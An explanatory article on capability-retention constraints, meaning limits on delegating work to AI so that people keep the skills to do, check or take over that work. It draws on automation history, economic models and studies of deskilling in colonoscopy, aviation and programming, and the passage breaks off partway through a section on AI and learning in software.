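# Capability-retention constraints: keeping people in valuable and risky work shared with AI

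## What is a capability-retention constraint?

A capability-retention constraint is a limit on how an organisation divides work between people and AI systems, meant to keep the people able to do, check or take over that work later. The idea grew out of a much older field that studies how to divide tasks between humans and machines that work together.

Suppose four software developers, one of them new to the trade, maintain the appointment system for a group of clinics. Their AI can write the design, the routine code and the tests. The manager has twenty tasks of roughly equal size for next month and must decide which ones the developers will still do. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), a framework for simulating such choices in software and manufacturing, uses costs of €50 an hour for a developer and €2 for the AI. A manager who looked only at the month's budget would therefore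 give the AI nearly everything. But the experienced developers became good at their job by doing some of these kinds of task, and the newcomer has not done them yet.

### Dividing a task

Work allocation is the manager's decision about which tasks, or parts of tasks, a person does and which an AI system does. The manager seldom assigns everything to one or the other. Pelechano and colleagues distinguish five collaboration modes, or ways of dividing one task. They describe each mode by its participation shares, the fractions of the task that the human and the AI do, which add up to one.

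| Mode | Human share | AI share | In the clinics' team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 1 | 0 | A developer designs the new booking rules without the AI |
| Copilot | more than half | less than half | The developer designs them and the AI drafts pieces on request |
| Peer | about half | about half | The developer writes the rules while the AI writes the tests |
| Supervised | less than half | more than half | The AI writes both and the developer checks them before release |
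| Autonomous | 0 | 1 | The AI writes and releases both |

Copilot, peer and supervised work all count as shared execution, because the human and the AI each do part of the task. These labels describe who leads, and the shares of work can vary a little without changing the label. In Pelechano and colleagues' scheme, the AI's share in copilot mode can rise to 55 per cent when the developer is tired or the task is complex, but the developer remains the accountable lead.

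An autonomy cap is a rule that sets the most independent mode the AI may have on a task, so a cap at "supervised" lets the manager choose any mode except autonomous. The delegation level is the fraction of tasks handed to AI over a period. If the manager hands over fourteen of the twenty tasks, the delegation level is 0.7, regardless of which fourteen they are.

Participation shares measure how much of a task a person does but not which part, and this weakens anything built on them. Trifonov and Levit (2026) point out in *The generative paradox*, a position paper on AI in education, that a person may produce or edit the finished piece after the AI has framed the problem and picked the strategy. A developer who draws the diagrams for a design that the AI chose may well have done half the work, but probably not the half that develops their design skill. Trifonov and Levit propose that the designer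 of the work name the "consequential act", the step that develops the skill, in advance and keep that step open to the person.

### The three limits

The limits apply to two kinds of task. A high-value task exercises skills worth keeping, which for Pelechano and colleagues means high technical depth or creativity. A risky task is complex and critical enough that a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose eight of the team's twenty tasks are high-value, such as redesigning the booking rules or finding out why some appointments vanish. Two of the eight are also risky: moving the live patient records to a new database and rewriting the code that controls who may read them.

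The manager could then impose three limits, here with invented figures:

- The AI may do at most two of the eight high-value tasks alone.
- People must do at least 40 per cent of the high-value work, counted over all eight tasks.
- A person and the AI must carry out the two risky tasks together.

A team can satisfy some of these constraints while violating others. If the AI leads all eight high-value tasks and a developer contributes 15 per cent to each by checking the result, the AI does none of them alone, so the cap holds, but the human share is far below the minimum. If the developers instead do four tasks and leave four to the AI, the human share is 50 per cent, comfortably above the minimum, but the AI does twice as many tasks alone as the cap permits. The manager can also satisfy both limits while giving the AI the two tasks that could expose patients' records, because if people do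 70 per cent of the other six, they still do just over half of the high-value work.

Under joint execution, a developer who moves the patient records entirely by hand also breaks the rule, because the AI did no part of the task. The human-only mode would preserve skill at least as well, so requiring joint execution makes sense only if the AI's contribution to a risky task is worth having for its own sake.

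Pelechano and colleagues call the minimum human share and the joint execution of risky tasks "capability-retention constraints". They put the cap on autonomous high-value work one step earlier, among their conditions for acceptable work design, beside a limit on monotony (lack of variety in work). But the cap belongs with the other two constraints because all three limit how much valuable work is done without people.

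In the simulations of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people instead do a fixed fraction of their tasks without AI, for example on one AI-free day in a five-day week. This rule is easier to enforce than a participation share, but it doesn't account for which tasks fall on the AI-free day. Like HAAS, it exists as a model. Researchers have so far studied the constraints mostly in simulations and mathematics, while experiments on people have mainly tested how AI use affects skill.

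### Older answers to the same question

The classic treatment of how to divide work between humans and machines is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists for the American Air Navigation Development Board. In two lists, they compared humans with the machines of the day. They judged humans better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once.

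Someone who applied the lists literally to the clinics' team would compare the AI with the developers, task by task, and give each task to the better performer. Fitts and colleagues cautioned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. That caveat has proved important because entries move out of the human column as machines improve, and a manager who allocates by comparison alone gives people less and less to do, starting with whatever the AI has most recently learned to do well.

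The same report outlines four degrees of human participation in air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and human control aided by good displays and computers. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank later set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four classes of function that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On their model, the team's AI could rank high on analysis if it read every error log, and low on selection if a developer chose the repair.

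A level of automation describes how control is divided at a given moment. The level is the same on the operator's first day as after two years of doing nothing by hand. So neither the lists nor the levels account for how the current allocation affects later skill, although people in the field knew about that effect from the start. Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, but wrote, "We have not considered this problem directly". Bainbridge (1983) made the problem central, arguing that automation can leave people responsible for rare failures while taking away the practice they need to handle them. *What to Automate* (2013) includes skill degradation among the common problems of a fixed level of automation, and presents adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level to suit the operator's needs, as one way to avoid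 them.

The closest precedent for a retention constraint is an aviation rule. The design standard of the FAA, the US regulator, requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at any level of automation. The FAA's reasons are mostly immediate concerns, such as keeping users aware of the system's state and able to respond quickly in an emergency, but they include the possible long-term loss of knowledge or skills. The rule does not specify how much activity is enough.

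Trifonov and Levit use the term "developmental function allocation" for dividing work between people and AI in a way that counts the capability people gain or keep as an outcome, weighed with current performance. A capability-retention constraint is a blunt way of doing this. It sets a minimum level of human involvement and lets cost, quality and speed determine the rest of the allocation.

### Four things called deskilling

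Writers on automation use "deskilling" to mean at least four different things, and any one of them could happen to the clinics' team without the others.

The most obvious way people lose a capability is skill decay. For example, a developer who could once trace a fault through the code by hand may no longer be able to after some years of AI help. Pilots who rely on autopilot can lose their manual flying skills in the same way.

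For newcomers, the risk is never-skilling, where AI does the work through which they would normally learn. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrowly scoped tasks, which organisations are likely to hand over to AI first. The same problem can arise without AI or any other automation. Fitts and colleagues found that most air-route control centres had arranged their new flight progress boards in a way that kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so the assistants got little on-the-job training as controllers. They predicted that the aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools.

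A third use of the word concerns jobs. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers break skilled work into simple parts and keep the planning for themselves, so that the remaining jobs demand less of workers. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, similarly use the word for automation that leaves people with work requiring less skill than the original job. One of their examples is an experiment by Campero and colleagues in which programmers reproduced a web page, some of them with a language model that generated the code. Fifty people who were not programmers did the same task with the model, and 95 per cent of them finished in about the time the professionals took. The task required less skill with the model, but no one in the experiment lost the ability to program, so it would be a mistake to cite such results as evidence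 that workers' abilities decline.

Finally, an organisation as a whole can lose a capability. Crowston and Bolici recount a case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a company whose accountants relied on highly automated software. Eventually neither the accountants nor the company could carry out a particular accounting process without it. The company discovered this when it switched to a less automated package, which caused disruption. The accountants' skills had decayed in that case, but an organisation can also lose a capability when everyone's skills are intact. If the only two developers who understand the clinics' records database retire, the team loses that understanding.

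Each of these needs its own evidence. To establish decay, a researcher has to compare a person's unassisted performance, meaning how well they do the task without the AI, with their earlier performance. To establish never-skilling, the researcher has to compare the person with similar beginners who learned some other way. Trifonov and Levit add that unassisted performance that fails to improve is not by itself a sign of deterioration.

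The distinction also affects how a manager should write the constraint. If a minimum human share applies to the team as a whole, the most experienced developer can fill it alone. That developer stays in practice, but the newcomer learns nothing and the team depends on one person. HAAS cannot show this problem because each of its simulation runs contains one human and one AI. A manager worried about never-skilling would have to set the minimum for each person, or at least for the beginners.

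### Retention and oversight

Human-oversight rules also put a person into work that an AI could do alone, but they protect the present decision, while a retention constraint protects what the developers will be able to do next year. The European Union's AI Act, which Pelechano and colleagues cite as one reason for governing allocation, imposes oversight duties for high-risk uses of AI. A rule that a developer must approve every change before it reaches the clinics is a small-scale example of oversight.

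Oversight and retention can each exist without the other. If the four developers approve every change for a year but write no code themselves, the manager has fully followed the oversight rule but may still have a team that could not rebuild the booking system. If the newcomer writes one module a month by hand and releases it without review, that helps retention but provides no oversight. The manager would also check the two rules differently, using a log of approvals for oversight and asking people to work without the AI for retention.

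The difference between an oversight rule and a retention constraint is most awkward in the supervised mode. This mode fully satisfies an oversight rule because a person validates the result before anyone applies it. How far it serves the purpose of a retention constraint depends on whether checking finished work maintains the skill of producing it.

Over time, oversight depends on people retaining their skills, because a reviewer has to be able to recognise a bad change. Trifonov and Levit distinguish this competence from authority, since a person may be able to detect an error without being permitted to override the system, or have formal permission without being able to detect errors. A rule requiring approval provides only the permission. Having people and AI carry out risky tasks together could support both oversight and skill retention, since a person who works on today's transfer of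 patient records also gets practice for the next one. But the easiest way to comply is a quick approval at the end, so a manager who also wants the developer to get practice has to specify which part of the task the developer does.

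## Why keep people in valuable work that an AI system could do?

The manager of the clinics' team pays €50 an hour for a developer and €2 for the AI, so a limit that keeps developers in the work needs a strong justification. Its defenders give four arguments: people must be able to take over when the AI fails, they must be able to judge its work, beginners need somewhere to learn, and the people who now divide the work have too little reason to protect these skills or this training. Each argument depends on a premise that is true in only some workplaces.

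### Taking over when the AI fails

The first argument comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who then face rare failures without the practice to handle them. Taking over from the automation also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

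Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall best the knowledge they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

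This argument applies only when a person has to take over, and Bainbridge did not think that was always so. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, people can't respond in time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. Manual skill matters when people have time to act but can't simply stop. If the clinics' AI goes down for a day while the developers are adding a feature, they can wait, but if it goes down halfway through moving the patient records, someone has to finish the move or reverse it.

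The argument also assumes that only real work keeps people in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. So the argument shows that people need practice, but it does not show that they need a share of production. Unlike exercises, real work does keep people informed about the current state of the system. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who has practised on exercises but hasn't looked at the booking system for six months would need much longer.

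### Judging the AI's work

AI-written work can also look finished and be wrong. In an amended stock-market filing, covered in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Nobody can read 45 times as much code as carefully as before, so reviewers have to know which parts need the closest checking.

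The argument for retention, that reviewers learn where to look by writing code themselves, covers only part of their job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes judgment (knowing what to want and what counts as success) from skill at evaluating output. Engineers who direct Claude exercise their judgment every day, and the paper finds no obvious reason why delegation would erode it. Skill at evaluating output is more likely to fade without practice.

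Organisations can also automate much of the checking. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), by the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, models what happens then. In their model, reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable, and their own skill decays unless the organisation pays for practice or training. Skill helps reviewers catch errors even while the checker works, but it adds less when the checker is better, so the organisation pays for less of it. The table gives the percentage of errors that three organisations catch, each after a long period in which its checker has worked.

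| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| Intermediate | 91.1 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| More informative | 99.3 | 21.5 | 71.5 |

The organisation with the best checker has given up all routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers do little better than people untrained for the task, who would catch about 13 per cent of errors. The gap then narrows because the organisation starts rebuilding at once.

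These figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and not all of them support retention. Averaged over a long run in which the checker sometimes works and sometimes fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the one with the worst. An organisation that cares only about its total number of errors should buy the better checker and let the skill shrink. Keeping more skill makes sense if errors do more damage while the checker is down, or if they become more frequent then, for instance because one software change both disables the checker and introduces new faults.

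### Training the next experts

Junior staff's routine work has traditionally funded their training. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. That income covers the associate's salary and the time seniors spend teaching. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has little left to offer in exchange for training.

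Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how this could affect a whole economy. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert's project consists of routine tasks. Machines do some of them, and the expert hires novices for the rest. A novice who works beside an expert absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge, practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, and becomes an equally skilled expert in the next period. Novices therefore accept lower wages to work with the best experts. But they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future know-how, so the lowest wage they can accept is zero.

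Suppose each project has five tasks, machines can do one of them, and each of the other four takes one novice. An expert then needs four novices. If there are as many novices as experts, the best quarter of the experts hire all the novices, and the other experts run no projects.

Now machines become able to do two more of the tasks, so each expert needs only two novices. The best quarter of the experts hire half of the novices, and the other half go to the next-best quarter, who can now run projects too. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine tasks better than novices and more experts are producing. Every novice still has a job, but half of them now learn from less skilled mentors, and they will pass on what they learned when they become mentors themselves. As a result, the best experts' methods spread more slowly, and growth can fall.

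In Ide's model, this can leave present and future generations worse off in total. A novice who lost a place with a top expert would have been willing to use future earnings to pay for it, but has no way to do so. The expert therefore has no reason to consider the novice's lost earnings when a machine can do the work.

Automation can also increase the number of novices who get trained. If it saves supervision time, an expert can run more projects at once. An expert who goes from one project with four novices to three projects with two novices each trains six people instead of four. Ide considers the early evidence on junior employment preliminary but more consistent with displacement. There is better evidence that mentors matter. In a study of a Fortune 500 company by Emanuel and colleagues, which Ide cites, younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues,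 and later wrote better code.

So a minimum human share for each developer would not be enough for the clinics' manager. It would give the newcomer work, but the newcomer might do all of it alone. The manager would also have to arrange for the newcomer to work with the best developer.

Whether training remains profitable depends on how much a novice still has to learn. Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end the career path. As Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026),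 AI raises both the floor, by doing beginners' work, and the ceiling, by making trained people more productive. The succession argument is therefore strong only where the floor rises faster than the ceiling.

### Why organisations may not protect skills on their own

A manager who accepts these arguments can have developers keep practicing their skills without a formal limit on delegation to AI. The argument for a binding limit is that whoever divides the work gains from delegating now, while much of the loss comes later or falls on someone else.

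When people lose skills, some of the harm falls on other employers and on customers. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that a competitive firm has no reason to pay for training in skills that workers can take elsewhere, since it would then have to match the wages other firms offer or lose the workers. In Gan and Gan's illustration with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors catches 50 per cent of them when the checker first fails, while one that bears only 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent.

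The broadest argument for keeping people in such work concerns knowledge that everyone shares. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who, by working through a problem, learn about their own case and also add a little to general knowledge. An AI recommendation tailored to the case makes that effort less necessary, so people make less of it, and general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. If effort responds strongly enough to this reduced need and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge in the model eventually vanishes, even though each person makes good use of the AI throughout.

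This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model uses identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, and argues that adding overlap would change the model's conclusions about stability. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It treats the decline as partial evidence for the mechanism, but concludes that collapse is not inevitable.

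Even if the model is right, reserving a share of one company's work for people is a poor remedy. Four developers who keep writing code by hand add nothing to general knowledge unless they share what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of human-generated knowledge always helps. The policy the MIT Stone Center derives from their model, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy, is much more drastic than reserving tasks for people.

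Workers may not limit their own use of AI either. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier and excellent work only somewhat easier. A firm then has to pay more to get excellent work, and may settle for a narrower, worse-paid job with lower standards. In the paper's model, workers who can adopt AI on their own do so even when the outcome leaves both them and the firm worse off.

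The labour market gives some protection, though. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), firms that can't compete on pay may compete by offering jobs that build skill. If workers respond strongly to such offers, firms can invest more in skill than they would if nobody could leave. But those firms compete hardest for people whose skill is already close to the AI's. A firm that wants only a fallback invests most in its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn, but this pattern can reverse once workers can change jobs. So the market is least likely to protect beginners, the people the succession argument is about.

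In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), the management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski described a related tension, which they call the automation–augmentation paradox. In automation a machine takes over a task, and in augmentation people and machines do it together. Firms tend to choose between them, but over time each depends on the other. People who work closely with a machine learn how to automate the task, and a firm needs capable people again when conditions change and the automated version no longer fits. They warn against overemphasising either one, so their argument also counts against keeping people in every task.

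### The case for letting skills go

People have always handed work to tools, and they seldom regret it. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, note that offloading is often adaptive and that delegating part of a task can extend what a person can do overall. Professional writers surveyed for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) cut back on maintaining skills such as proofreading and summarising, and some described skill maintenance as time-consuming. A writer who no longer proofreads well but has a dependable proofreader may have lost nothing that matters. But some respondents had stopped developing new skills altogether, which is harder to defend as a sensible use of effort.

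A stronger claim is that giving up some tasks makes the remaining work better. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this depends on which tasks are automated. When automation removes the simpler tasks of an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise and pays better, but when it removes the most complex tasks, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. If so, a manager who hands over only routine code to AI might end up with more expert developers.

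The difficulty is never-skilling, where people never develop expertise in the first place. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a response to Autor in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that AI can take away the early-career struggle with methods, data and cases that used to build judgment. Autor and Thompson explain why expertise becomes more valuable, but higher pay for experts doesn't by itself give beginners a way to become experts. AI might provide one. Riva and colleagues cite a trial in which physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, but that tutor was designed to teach, unlike a coding assistant, which is meant to finish the code.

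The most serious objection grants that skills fade and asks what they are worth. If the AI is better than people and nearly always available, retained skill is an insurance policy with a high premium and few claims. *The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a formula, derived from the work of Singh and colleagues, that shows how high the premium could be. Let *h* be the share of work in which a person stays engaged, π the probability that the AI fails, φ the rate at which people learn from its failures, and γ the rate at which skill erodes when they are not engaged. Skill holds steady or grows only if learning at least matches erosion:

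φπ*h* ≥ γ(1 − *h*), so *h* must be at least γ / (φπ + γ).

If φ and γ are equal, people must stay engaged in 67 per cent of the work when the AI fails half the time, and in 91 per cent when it fails one time in ten. As the AI improves, people must keep more of the work to maintain their skill, even though they will need it less often. The paper's estimate is that radiologists must stay engaged in more than nine cases in ten.

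That would make retention far too expensive, but the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. If checking a correct result teaches half as much as checking a wrong one, the required share for an AI that fails one time in ten drops from 91 to about 65 per cent. The share still rises as the AI improves, but much more slowly. A radiologist who reads a scan alone presumably gets some practice whether or not the AI would have been right, so the share actually needed is probably well below nine cases in ten.

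Gan and Gan's figures suggest that retaining skill has a more moderate cost. As their checker improves from the worst to the best, the organisation's total cost per period, including the harm from errors, falls from 1.835 to 0.701 units. With the best checker, requiring the organisation to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during a failure adds 0.106 units, or about 15 per cent, which still leaves the total far below that with the worst checker.

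Organisations also have cheaper substitutes for skill. Gan and Gan conclude that an organisation can need little or no human reserve if it has a second checker, brings in outside experts, or suspends the service until the first checker returns. Reviewers can also flag work more readily during a failure. If they accept false alarms on 20 per cent of correct work instead of 5 per cent, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5 per cent, with no additional skill. Although Gan and Gan take the loss of skill seriously, they find "no general justification for maximizing the human share of work".

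The insurance objection holds for many skills, but not for those where an outage would do serious harm, no substitute would arrive in time, and people would need months or years to relearn the work.

### Which skills merit protection

These conditions suggest a rough test. For each skill, the manager estimates how likely the team is to need it in a given year when the AI has failed or someone has withdrawn it, how much each week without the skill would cost, and how many weeks the team would need to rebuild it. Multiplying the three gives an expected yearly loss to compare with the cost of practice. Here are invented figures for two of the developers' skills:

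| | Restoring patient records | Writing routine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of needing the skill without the AI, per year | 5% | 20% |
| Cost per week without it | €40,000 | €500 |
| Weeks to rebuild it | 12 | 1 |
| Expected yearly loss | €24,000 | €100 |
| Extra cost of 100 hours' practice a year | €4,800 | €4,800 |

The team is four times as likely to need to write tests without the AI as to restore records without it, yet only the ability to restore records is worth protecting. If a contractor could arrive within a week, the expected loss from being unable to restore records would fall to €2,000, and that skill would no longer be worth practising either.

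The estimates have to include harm to patients as well as the company's own losses, or the test will repeat the incentive problem. They also have to include a skill's value in learning other skills. If newcomers learn to restore records partly by writing tests, the company should reserve some test-writing for them, even though the experienced developers can give it up.

When skill is slow to rebuild, a team also needs to start with more than the work requires, because skill keeps fading until new training takes effect. In an example from Gan and Gan, a team loses 10 per cent of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The team must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs to avoid falling below the required level before the training helps.

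The likelihood of failure is the hardest of the three to estimate, because the manager sees few failures from a dependable AI. Gan and Gan point out that setting a fixed minimum level of skill doesn't require this estimate. The manager could set such a minimum for restoring patient records, where misjudging the odds would be very harmful, and use the rough calculation for everything else.

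## Does working with AI erode people's skills?

People who use AI while learning something new usually learn less of it, unless the AI works as a tutor or they use it to understand the work. There is much less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have.

A developer who struggles when the AI is down may have lost a skill, never learned it, or just be trying less hard that day. The clinics' manager would respond differently in each case. Reserving work for experienced developers makes sense if they would otherwise lose skills, but it does little for a newcomer who needs teaching or for someone who is trying less hard.

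### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The study compared these unassisted colonoscopies with ones done in the three months before the software was introduced.

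Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of unassisted examinations (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about 21 per cent, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

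The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest fall, so its first three months may have been unusually good. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

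Fading skill is unlikely to explain the whole fall. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also lower than before, although that difference could be due to chance. Fading skill would explain this only if the AI failed to make up for it, whereas patients with fewer adenomas would explain both lower rates. The doctors also had plenty of practice without AI, doing at least 648 unaided examinations in the second period, only 18 per cent fewer than in the first. It would be surprising if doctors with an average of 27 years' experience lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months while doing nearly half of their examinations unaided.

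A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

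| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the phases before and after its use. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate of 31 per cent lower falls outside that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, but a loss half as large is still possible.

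The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones may have been improving with time, which would hide any harm from the AI. Three doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors also estimated polyp size by eye. The AI never raised the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may hardly have relied on it, which would have given their skills little chance to erode.

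Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of when the researchers measured performance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the fall in the Polish doctors' performance may have come from a temporary change in how they looked at the screen. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which both studies cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, which supports this explanation.

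In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to flag polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, Yuichi Mori and two colleagues from the Polish study described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for rigorous trials. Mori also worked on the Norwegian trial.

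Evidence from the rest of medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after a hospital introduced AI. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time.

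### Pilots, accountants and experienced programmers

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks.

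The main weakness is that Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how much of each the pilots had lost. Other aviation research is less reassuring about manual skill. In their reply to the letters, the Polish authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skill.

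If the pattern Casner and colleagues found also holds in software, the clinics' developers might keep writing decent code long after they become slow at working out why the booking system is failing. Nobody has tested this directly.

The clearest example of experienced workers losing a skill is still the accountants Rinta-Kahila studied, who could no longer do some routine tasks without their software. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that they had used it continuously for more than ten years. The software was not AI, and this was a single case with no comparison group. But the accountants had handed over those tasks completely, and for far longer than anyone has used today's AI.

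Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 was the nearest equivalent to an outage for programmers. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Experienced developers were no less productive overall during the ban, though they were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

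This is somewhat reassuring about experienced developers. But at the time of the study, ChatGPT had been public for about four months, and it did far less of the work than current coding agents do. The study also compared working with ChatGPT to working without it, so it cannot show whether developers' unassisted performance had changed since they started using it.

### Less effort on the day

One experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) had 667 people solve 14 fraction problems. A randomly chosen 349 could use an AI assistant for the first 11 problems but not the last three. The other 318 worked without AI throughout. The people who had used AI did worse on the last three problems and gave up more readily.

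The people who used AI can't have forgotten fractions over eleven problems. They may have been less willing to work at a problem once they were used to getting answers, but the other group had also just had more practice, which could explain the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise argues that a drop in performance straight after using AI in such experiments does not establish lasting skill loss.

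Merely expecting help can have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support. If something like this happened in the Polish centres, more unassisted work would not necessarily help, since the doctors were already doing a lot of it. They might benefit more from seeing their unassisted detection rates, so they could notice when they were becoming less careful.

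Effort can also make a long study hard to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research by Rani and colleagues in which people used AI over several weeks. They got more answers right with its help, but showed no detectable improvement on the questions they answered before each use. They got worse from week to week on new questions they answered straight after using it. The study had no group that never used AI, so there is no way to know whether people were learning less, trying less or just getting bored.

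### Learning new skills in software

The evidence that AI reduces learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who uses it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

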